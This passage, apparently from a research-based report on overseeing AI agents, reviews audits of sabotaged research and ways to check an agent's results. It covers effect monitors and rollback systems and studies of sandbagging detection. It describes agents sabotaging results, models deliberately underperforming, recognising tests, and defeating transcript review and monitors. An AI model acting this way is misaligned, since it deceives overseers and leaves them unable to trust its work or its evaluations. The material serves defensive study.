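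Twenty-five auditors, with varying experience of AI research, did 104 audits. For each project they received the question, the final report, the code, and a log of file changes and commands. They could rerun code, conduct new experiments and use AI assistants, and they also had two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and at the end they estimated the probability that it had been.

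The median estimated probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with an uncertainty range of 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Flagging projects with an estimate of at least 54% caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and falsely flagged 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotaged projects but falsely flagged 73% of the honest ones. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 alarms at the 54% threshold would be false.

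The honest projects attracted so much suspicion because real research contains mistakes, dead ends and questionable choices. An auditor who finds one of these still has to decide whether it was deliberate and whether it changed the conclusion.

Identifying the specific flaws was harder still. The 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 flaws, 17 of which distorted the main conclusion. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a flaw and did so fully in 27 cases (17%) and partly in 14. Sixteen of the flaws were not identified even partly by any auditor. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth identified it partly, but none found the other two. A team that corrected only that flaw would still have had a wrong result.

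AI auditors did at least as well as people, though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26%, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74. Given the small number of projects, their lead could be due to chance.

One person, who already knew the honest results, carried out all the sabotage. A saboteur without this knowledge might do worse. Shenoy and colleagues also think that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do much better. But the auditors had unusually good material, including a record of how the researcher did the work, and most users of an agent will have less.

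### Checking one late-payment figure

Checking whether the answer is right can be easier for an auditor than looking for something suspicious in the work, and it doesn't require any theory about the agent's motives.

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent what share of last quarter's invoices customers paid late. The company will tighten its credit terms if the figure is above 15%. Customers paid 200 of the 1,000 invoices late, so the correct answer is 20%. But the agent builds a table that leaves out 100 of the late invoices. It reports 100/900, or 11.1%, and the credit terms stay as they are. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and every step was relevant to the task.

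To check the result independently, the manager asks a colleague to calculate the figure from the original records with separate code, and the colleague gets 20%. If that takes too long, the colleague can pick 50 invoices at random from the original records and look for each one in the agent's table. Since 10% of the invoices are missing from the table, the chance of finding all 50 is below half a percent. The sample has to come from the original records because a sample from the agent's table can't include an invoice that the agent left out.

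The manager can test for the kinds of error they have thought of by inserting cases with known answers. For example, before the agent starts, the manager adds ten invented late invoices to a copy of the records. If the agent's method drops late invoices at random, each with a 50% chance, the chance that it keeps all ten is 1 in 1,024. But if it drops only the late invoices of one large customer, it will keep all ten unless some of them carry that customer's name.

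**Comparing several runs or models.** The manager gives the same question to two other models, and both answer 20%. At least one answer must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. The manager then compares the tables and finds that one has 900 rows and the others have 1,000. Shenoy and colleagues suggest a version of this check for research, though they haven't tested it. They would rerun an important experiment with small changes, so that a sabotaged result would have to remain plausible in every variant.

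The manager can also check the figure against later results. Suppose customers pay 80 of the next 400 invoices late. At a rate of 11.1%, the manager would have expected about 44, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. However, customers may be paying later for some new reason, such as a recession. By then, the company has also spent months giving credit based on a wrong figure.

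These checks can show that 11.1% is wrong without showing why the invoices are missing. The agent may have followed an attacker's instruction, or it may have removed incomplete records in good faith without noticing that late invoices were more often incomplete. The manager can correct the figure either way, but the cause matters more for deciding whether to trust the agent's other work. To decide that, the manager would have to check several more of its results.

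A saboteur that spoiled only a few results would be harder to catch this way. Current models seem bad at acting that rarely. Anthropic told several models to take a harmless action in 1% of their responses. Without a source of randomness or a procedure to follow, none took it in 4,000 attempts.

### When the checks fail

A known-answer check works only if the agent treats the inserted cases like the rest. It gives false reassurance if the agent recognises the invented invoices and handles only those correctly. Anthropic's investigators looked for signs of such recognition inside Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour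 changed, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would behave well only on the inserted cases.

In new research, there may be no known answer to compare with. A surprising result is only weak evidence of sabotage, because honest results often surprise experts too. Before six of the honest projects, Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the main findings. On average, 40% of the predictions were fully correct and 33% were wrong, after weighting each question by its importance. Ten AI models did about as well. A saboteur who produces the expected answer will attract no attention. However, the difficulty of predicting results also makes some sabotage harder, because a saboteur who can't predict the honest result may not know which way to distort it.

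Several models can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three models each get 10% of such questions wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.1% of questions. But if half of each model's errors come from something that misleads all three, such as a badly labelled column in the payment records, all three will be wrong on at least 5% of questions, 50 times as many. Models trained on similar data may also share misconceptions, and an attacker's document will reach every model that reads the folder it is in.

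The audits contain evidence both for and against relying on several reviewers. With half credit for partial identification, a single human audit found 22% of the flaws on average, while all the human audits of a project combined found 47%. People and models also noticed different things. Yet even when Shenoy and colleagues pooled all the audits by people and models, 13 of the 33 flaws had not been fully identified, including five that distorted a main conclusion. Achieving these results in practice would also require someone to pick out the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones, because auditors often gave the right explanation little weight and listed mistaken ones beside it.

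A model might also grade work by its own model family too leniently. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade examples of unacceptable behaviour and told it in some cases that another copy of Claude was responsible. In those cases, its scores were about 0.1 points higher out of 10. A developer can avoid this small bias by not telling the reviewer who did the work, but that would not help with errors that both models make.

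Recomputing the late-payment figure takes an afternoon at most, but repeating a research project may take as much work as the original. The projects in the audit study could take up to two weeks. Few organisations will repeat all their work, so they have to choose what to repeat, and a capable saboteur may be able to guess what they will miss. Before seeing any audits, the saboteur in the study rated how easy each attack would be to find. No person or model even partly identified any flaw in the projects whose attacks it had rated hardest to find.

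People were still suspicious of those projects (AUROC 0.75), though that figure is very uncertain because the analysis counted only two attacks. If it is accurate, a vague suspicion could be a reason to repeat an experiment even when nobody can say what is wrong with it. For work that takes less effort to redo, the finance manager could recompute every figure that affects credit terms and a random selection of the rest, so that the agent can't predict which results will go unchecked.

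## Checking effects before they become permanent

Recomputing a figure reveals a mistake after the agent has made it. This may be soon enough for a number in a report, but not for a deleted database or a sent email. A monitor can instead record what an action reads, changes, deletes or sends, and compare this with what the user requested and allowed, before anything becomes permanent.

The text of an action may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same short command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only the build folder. In the other, a project file defines "clean" differently, so the command deletes the source code and its history. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases (see Section 4).

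### Four types of effect

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools into four types by what a call does to the world. The examples below are from the invoice repair.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes something from its arguments alone | Works out last Friday's date | Don't call it if the value is already known |
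| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Opens the error log | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Edits the export code | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Emails the supplier | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Paying money also counts as destructive.

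Each tool also has a list of the resources it reads and writes, and a label for whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice leaves the same result as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, because a second call sends the recipient another copy.

Kovalenko and Redchych call a run effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

- The user confirmed every destructive call after the agent proposed it.
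- The agent repeated no write that isn't idempotent.
- The agent read the relevant state before each write.

A program can check these conditions by replaying the recorded calls against the tools' declarations, so it doesn't need a model to judge them. In one set of tests, the researchers' small base model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times.

None of the conditions depends on relevance to the task, but they cover order and consent rather than content. If the finance manager confirms an email to the supplier without noticing the bank details in it, the run is still effect-safe.

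The check also relies on accurate declarations of what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks are advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools in which such marks were widespread but too coarse to describe what a call does.

### Requested and actual effects

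Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state what has to be true for a check on effects to work. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor checked for action *a*, and Eff(S, a) the set that the action actually produces when the system is in state *S*. The condition is:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

Every actual effect (Eff) must be among those the monitor checked (Req). Suppose the invoice agent runs a helper script, and the monitor approves one effect, an edit to the export code. If the script also changes the remote login settings, that change is in Eff but not in Req, and the approval didn't cover it.

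The condition becomes more useful when the user has set a fixed ceiling *B* on what the agent may ever do. With P as the permissions currently active, the monitor allows an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P, and P never exceeds B. Then:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can exceed the ceiling if this holds and every such effect passes through a monitor the agent can't alter. They point out that the result doesn't establish that an action serves the user's intent, or rule out information leaking through a combination of permitted effects.

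A provider can change a tool so that it no longer meets the condition. *ToolContractGate* (2026) points out that an operator may approve a tool by name, and its side effects can later change while the name stays the same. The paper proposes giving each tool a versioned contract and comparing every request with it. This detects stronger effects only if the request declares them, so a tool that misreported its effects could still pass.

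*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a contract for each task. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, required steps, acceptable sources for missing details, and conditions for completion. If the user wants a report sent to a project's owner, the contract can let the agent look up the owner's address in one place, but nothing it finds there can authorise a second email. Ordinary code checks each call against the contract. After the call, TraceGrant compares the actual tool, arguments and result with what it authorised. The agent can report success only when every required step has passed this comparison.

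No attack succeeded in 949 cases on AgentDojo or 400 on ASB, the benchmarks from Section 7. Under attack, agents completed 77% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo and 83% on ASB. TraceGrant concentrates on arguments that determine an effect's target or size, such as a recipient or an amount. It treats the body of a message as content and leaves its confidentiality to other controls, so a correctly addressed email to the supplier could still contain bank details.

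### How Cordon handles a task

A contract states which effects should occur. A system can check the actual effects by carrying out an action provisionally and inspecting the result. Cordon, the system from Chen and colleagues in Section 4, does this for a whole task. It borrows the transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or all fail.

Take the earlier example of the agent that diagnoses an outage from logs containing an API key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

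1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. The agent summarises the failures. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the problem. The note goes into a shadow copy of the files, where the agent can read it, and the real files stay as they were.
4. The agent sends a message to the team's Slack channel. Cordon holds the message in a queue, together with its destination and the origin of its text.
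5. Cordon checks the task as a whole. It finds a path from the secret through the summary to the channel, which isn't authorised to receive it. It cancels the message and discards the note.

Each call was justified on its own, but the evidence of harm was in how the calls were connected, so checking any single call would not reveal it.

If the whole task passes, Cordon copies the local changes to the real files and releases the messages. Its rule for this step, called committing, is:

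commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here *T* is the task, and *C* combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. The rule allows a commit only if *T* is valid under *C*, the outgoing effects *E* are still pending, and Cordon can still reverse the local writes *W* and deletions *D*.

Cordon tracks where text came from, much like the data labels in Section 7, so rewording or encoding the secret doesn't hide it. But a summary that leaves out the secret still comes from the logs, so Cordon may hold back a harmless message until someone approves it.

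### Cordon's results on 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including changes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of these effects before the agent committed them, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the agent committed them.

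In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command also added data to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted an unusually large number of files. Cordon detected the actual changes in the shadow copy and discarded them.

The comparison favours Cordon in several ways. The researchers built the workflows themselves, and the rules that Cordon enforces also helped to define what counted as a violation. They tested the rival defences using adapters, which are simplified versions that reproduce what information each kind of defence has and when it can act, rather than complete products. Each workflow tests one of nine kinds of defence against one of five kinds of risk. The 14 successes are therefore a total across separate defences, and a company that combined several might stop more. The results are good evidence that checking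 a whole task can reveal harm that is invisible in single calls, but they don't show how much harm Cordon would prevent in ordinary use.

The table gives the time and approvals on the same 45 workflows. The times include waiting for approval.

| How the reviewer responds | Average time per task | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | 0 |
| Approves everything | 31.35 seconds | 45 |
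| Rejects risky effects | 23.64 seconds | 36 |
| Some of each | 31.12 seconds | 40 |

Rejecting risky effects saved time because it ended harmful runs early. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, all three Cordon conditions were about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent. Harmless runs wouldn't be cut short in this way, so we can't infer from these times how much Cordon would slow them down. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). Chen and colleagues don't report how many approvals that harmless work required.

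They also tested recovery on five prepared failures, with 15 trials in total. Cordon's rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds, left no unwanted changes, and let the task resume every time. Two standard commands in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 unwanted file differences, and no task could resume. Adding a clean-up command let 12 of the 15 resume. In the other three, the agent had altered file permissions, which Git did not fully restore.

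### Dry runs

A dry run tries to find out what an action would do without letting it take effect. The simplest method is to have a model predict the consequences, as in *SafePred* (2026). Its failure analysis found that such a guard is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on predictions doesn't steadily improve safety.

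Developers can also replace real tools with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way, running 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The tests reveal faulty tool calls but not real side effects, because tools that would change something return invented responses. In *ETAS* (2026), a programming language for agents, the same contract governs both the real change and a dry run that leaves the files alone. An imitation can still behave differently from the real tool.

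A more faithful dry run executes the real command in an isolated copy of the system. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot, disconnects the network, and runs the command while recording its requests to the operating system. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. A language model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and explains the refusal to the agent.

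In one run, an agent called a script that was supposed to check a project's software dependencies. The script also read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. Caper's report included both actions, and the model blocked the command.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including the monitor for Anthropic's coding agent. On 682 tasks where a careless way of meeting the request causes harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the model received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false alarms didn't.

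The researchers built the second set of tasks, and its hidden tools only delete or overwrite files. Comparing the files before and after the run exposes such damage particularly well, so the gap may be smaller for other harms.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also runs commands in isolation but checks them with fixed rules instead of a model. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether blocks the second because the copy made the report confidential. When a script reads one file and writes another, Tether counts this as a transfer of data between them. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

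On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. It doesn't cover attacks through databases or background programs that it can't trace, or attacks that break no rule about files, data or networks.

Isolation limits what these methods can check. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool for writing command scripts, can accurately simulate changes to files, but it can't simulate a request for a remote server to delete a user's account, because there is no local copy of the account to act on. The paper suggests holding such requests for a person to approve.

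### Snapshots and rollback

Rollback lets an action take effect and reverses it if it turns out to be wrong. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes snapshots of an agent's files and running programs. For a remote database, it saves the original version of every row the agent changes so that it can restore those rows. It blocks requests it can't reverse. In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1–3% to completion time. The remote part is a prototype for databases.

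Many actions are only partly reversible. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which a hold on a flight is refundable, cancelling the hotel costs a fee, and nobody can recall the confirmation email. Reversing an action is itself an action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a reversal needs permissions, may fail, and may not remove every consequence.

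Rollback can cause harm. *ACRFence* (2026) tested restoring an agent to a point just before an irreversible action it had already taken, such as a payment. The restored agent had no record of the action and repeated it in all 10 trials. Without the restoration, no agent repeated it. Planarian reduces this danger by restoring the files but not the agent's memory, and by telling the agent about the rollback.

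Few systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

Both methods depend on recognising harmful effects, sometimes from uncertain evidence. A detector may give a file a 90% chance of containing private data, and a redaction tool may fail one time in ten. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate how high the risk could be after an agent combines several uncertain steps.

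In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that A still contains sensitive data is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is:

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

But the events may be related. The redaction tool might fail on the kind of data in A, in which case A remains sensitive up to 10% of the time. If B is sensitive only on other occasions, the total risk could reach 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the message under this calculation but send it under the first.

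The exact worst-case risk takes too long to compute for large tasks, so the researchers use an estimate that is never too low. At the strictest threshold on one benchmark, the estimate flagged every run whose true worst-case risk was too high, while a method that assumed independence flagged 60% of them. The estimate took about 0.2 seconds on average. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random and left out the more complicated runs, so these results show that the estimate closely matches the exact calculation, but not that it stops real leaks. Over a long run, the worst-case risk can also approach 100%, and the monitor would then block nearly everything.

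The three approaches suit different actions. For the invoice agent, a dry run works well for an edit to the export code, because the edit's immediate effects are all local. Rollback suits a correction to a customer's record, provided the system has saved the old version. Neither can undo an email to the supplier, so the monitor has to hold the email and decide whether to send it. If the monitor can't confirm that the bank details have been removed, an estimate of the probability that they have would help.

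### What checks on effects miss

A dry run of the backdoored patch in Section 5 would record only permitted edits and passing tests, because the dormant backdoor does no harm until someone enters the secret code. Wu and colleagues partly address this by including small text changes in Caper's report and telling the judging model to look for behaviour that will run later. But the model is then reviewing a diff, and it may explain the backdoor away, as the judges in Section 5 did.

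Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary delays can also invalidate an approval, for example if the user withdraws permission or a contact's details change while a message is queued. Holding messages until the end of a task makes this more likely. Cordon therefore checks the user's intent and permissions at the time of release, and limits each approval to one action, one destination and a set period.

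Outside services may also have effects that the agent's call doesn't reveal. For example, the accounting system might forward every export to another company. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to effects that Cordon can observe. For tools it can't inspect, Cordon either blocks the call or records it for a later audit. The agent also may not know whether a request took effect, since an error message doesn't prove that the request failed. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

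Finally, an effect can be exactly what the user allowed and still have the wrong content, as when the repaired export silently drops invoices. Sistla and colleagues argue that no formal rule can prevent attacks of this kind without making the agent much less useful. The finance manager can still add a condition for a particular result, such as requiring the export to contain as many invoices as the customer records. That would reveal missing invoices, but not wrong amounts.

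## Sandbagging, where the harm is missing effort

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, especially on an evaluation. The invoice agent sandbags if it can make a repair but tells the finance manager that it can't. Unlike the sabotage in Section 8, this leaves no bad work behind. The harm is that the manager has a false belief about what the agent can do, and may pay a contractor to make the repair.

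### Why the other checks find nothing

A relevance judge would pass every step the sandbagging agent takes. As Section 4 explained, the judge never scores the repair that the agent leaves out. It would also pass a wrong answer on an evaluation, because a wrong answer is as relevant to the question as the right one.

A reviewer finds an empty diff or a partial fix that does no damage. The agent stays within its permissions and sends out no private data. Section 9 of Zhang and Zhang requires an action's actual effects to be among those the monitor checked, and an action with no effects meets this condition automatically. A contract that lists required steps would show that the repair didn't happen, but not whether the agent could have made it.

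The false belief does more damage when it concerns a new model's dangerous abilities, because developers use tests of those abilities to choose safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the threshold for new weapons. There is no sign that the model faked these weaknesses. But if a model could fake them, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

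A model might sandbag to protect some aim of its own, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also describes other causes. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing requests may replace open refusals with quiet underperformance. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests on purpose.

### Five models and two teams

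Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could find sandbagging models that a red team was trying to hide. The red team, which had three or four people, prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a password, which could be any agreed feature of the text. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. On at least one test, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it.

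The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits and disguised the third to cause false alarms. They could score no more than five points below the models they came from.

A blue team of about the same size then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, for comparison.

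A verdict counted as correct if the blue team gave a sandbagger at least 90% or a harmless model at most 50%.

| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagger? | Estimate, phase one | Estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A large model that imitates a much smaller one on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A large model that underperforms only on hacking exercises | Yes | 93% | 49% |
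| Baobab | A model that overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switches languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A small model padded to look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three correct verdicts on average. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its estimates, because it could win only by reaching the 90% mark for the sandbaggers.

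### What misled the blue team

After the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had made Cedar from Llama-3.3-70B by training it to reproduce the small model's output, including the probability of each possible next word. One question was to count the musical instruments in a list that also contained a couch and four chairs. Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. The small model answered 6. Both wrong answers look like ordinary miscounting, and the red team had never trained Cedar on this kind of question.

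Harmless models often looked suspicious. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts found its score of 49.9% suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team mistook it for a larger model, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate.

The blue team also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagger's score to rise more than an honest model's. Cedar improved less than Yew. Some harmless models improved even with prompts unrelated to the task.

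Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave better evidence. The blue team had trained them to separate honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave Cedar high scores for deception on many of the tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had made both Baobab and Oak use, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

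The blue team did better in an earlier practice game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. These sandbaggers were easier to detect because the red team had trained them on the output of models it had told to underperform, and some of the resulting mistakes were obviously intentional. A detector that works on models told to sandbag may therefore fail on models that have learned to imitate a weaker model.

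### Training on a single correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team took a transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. The team trained the suspect model on that one transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the whole test. This is a form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, whatever was holding it back.

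Cedar's scores rose above its scores with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging, but later analysis found that Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points.

One worked example can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so when training on it raises the model's score on a whole test, the model probably had most of the ability already. The training only has to stop the model from answering poorly when the password is missing.

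But honest models also have abilities they don't fully use. They may lay out an answer badly or stop reasoning too early, and a good example can correct this too. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, which is why the blue team kept suspecting it. The small reference model also gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

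Some of Oak's 35-point gain was this ordinary improvement. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 can't have come from removing the sandbagging. The method probably also exaggerates improvements a little, because the blue team kept whichever version did best and some of that version's lead will have been luck.

Training on one task sometimes helped on others. One example from the science test raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. But training Oak on other tasks barely improved its score on the only task it sandbagged. An evaluator therefore needs a correct example from the task that the model is failing on purpose, and possibly nobody can write one for open-ended research.

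The example may also have to match the circumstances in which the model underperforms. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fail maths problems only when told it was under audit. 50 correct solutions given outside the audit did not restore its score.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging more than it disrupts the underlying ability. At the best noise level, scores rose by about 9% on average where the models were sandbagging and by about 4% where they weren't. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models that had simply been told to sandbag.

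Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on removing sandbagging, because that is easier than detecting it. If a developer trains every model on correct examples before testing it, the score is closer to what the model can do, whether or not it was holding back. Detection still matters to a developer who wants to know whether to trust the model with other work.

The game had only one blue team. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model and had no aims to protect. A model that was sandbagging for its own reasons might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere, which could make its full ability harder to elicit. It could also be easier to catch if it had to reason its way to each wrong answer.

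### Scoring worse than a guesser

A very low score can itself be evidence of sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 questions with four options each, and it gets every one wrong. If it knew nothing and guessed, it would get about five right. The chance of getting none right is:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 315.

A model that scores well below chance on several multiple-choice tests almost certainly isn't guessing. The simplest explanation is that it knows the answers and avoids them. Psychologists use the same logic to identify people who are faking memory problems. However, a flawed test can produce the same result, for example if its wrong options are unusually tempting.

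A more careful sandbagger would leave no such sign. Suppose a model could get 18 of the 20 right and deliberately gets 11. An honest model that knew 8 answers and guessed the other 12 would be expected to get the same score:

8 + 12 × 0.25 = 11

A total score doesn't show whether a model did its best or deliberately underperformed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this moderate sandbagging, so it may get easier as models improve.

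Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so random guessing would get about 50 right per subject. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 78.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They were able to avoid right answers, because their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% when Cacioli asked them for the option least likely to be correct. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse when told to underperform, but its scores moved towards chance without falling below it.

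### Too many answers in the middle

In a follow-up from April 2026, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli gave the same three models 2,000 questions with options labelled A to J. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B used a cruder method, choosing E for 51.2% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

Cacioli measured the pattern with normalised entropy, which describes how evenly the answers are spread across the ten letters. If *p* is the share of answers that go to each letter:

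H = −(p_A ln p_A + p_B ln p_B + … + p_J ln p_J) / ln 10

H is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. H fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when Llama-3-8B was sandbagging.

Cacioli then moved every option to a different letter to test whether the model was choosing by letter or by content. It still chose E 49.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E, far better than its honest score, and 4.3% when the correct answer was at A. On a test whose correct answers were mostly A, this model would have scored below chance without avoiding correct answers.

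An evaluator can run this check with little effort, using only the model's answers. But only one of the three models showed the pattern, and it was an old, small model following an explicit instruction. Even in that model, the result was clear only for the answers as a whole. On individual questions, it picked the same letter before and after the move 37.3% of the time, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation. Cacioli doesn't know how often other stressful prompts would produce the same pattern in an honest model. A more capable sandbagger could also spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters, and a model like Cedar, which copies a weaker model's choices, would probably reproduce that model's spread of letters.

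### Do deployed models sandbag unprompted?

All these results come from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. They show that sandbagging is possible and hard to detect, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

Some experiments give the model a reason to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that labels harmless questions as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The model's instructions warn that high scorers will be modified and can then no longer help users, but they also tell it to underperform covertly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can underperform in response to cues about an evaluation's consequences, without any training in deception. On coding tasks, however, the models wrote that they intended to sandbag and then produced correct code. Cacioli cites a 2024 study by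 Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models strategically underperformed without being told to, though in scenarios designed to encourage it.

Developers' own checks on recent models have found no sandbagging. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests, run on a version of the model trained to refuse less, and 300 from hacking tests. Another model rated each transcript out of 10 for signs that Mythos 5.1 had considered sandbagging or done it, and none scored above 1. One transcript stood out, but only because it had collapsed into gibberish. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar check of 1,000 transcripts from that earlier model, which looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

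These checks would probably catch a model that discussed its plan or made absurd mistakes. They are much weaker evidence against a model like Cedar, because they rely on reading transcripts, a method Cedar defeated. Anthropic describes its audit as lightweight.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that large-scale sandbagging would be very hard to hide across so many different tests when evaluators can compare the scores with those of earlier models. A sudden drop in one ability would stand out. But Mowshowitz adds that a model could pass every evaluation if it settled on a fairly simple strategy during training and nobody noticed at the time.

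Models are also getting better at recognising tests. According to cheema, recognising a test shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts (Section 8), up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those transcripts came from tests of behaviour rather than ability, so they aren't evidence of sandbagging, but a model has to recognise evaluations before it can underperform only on them.

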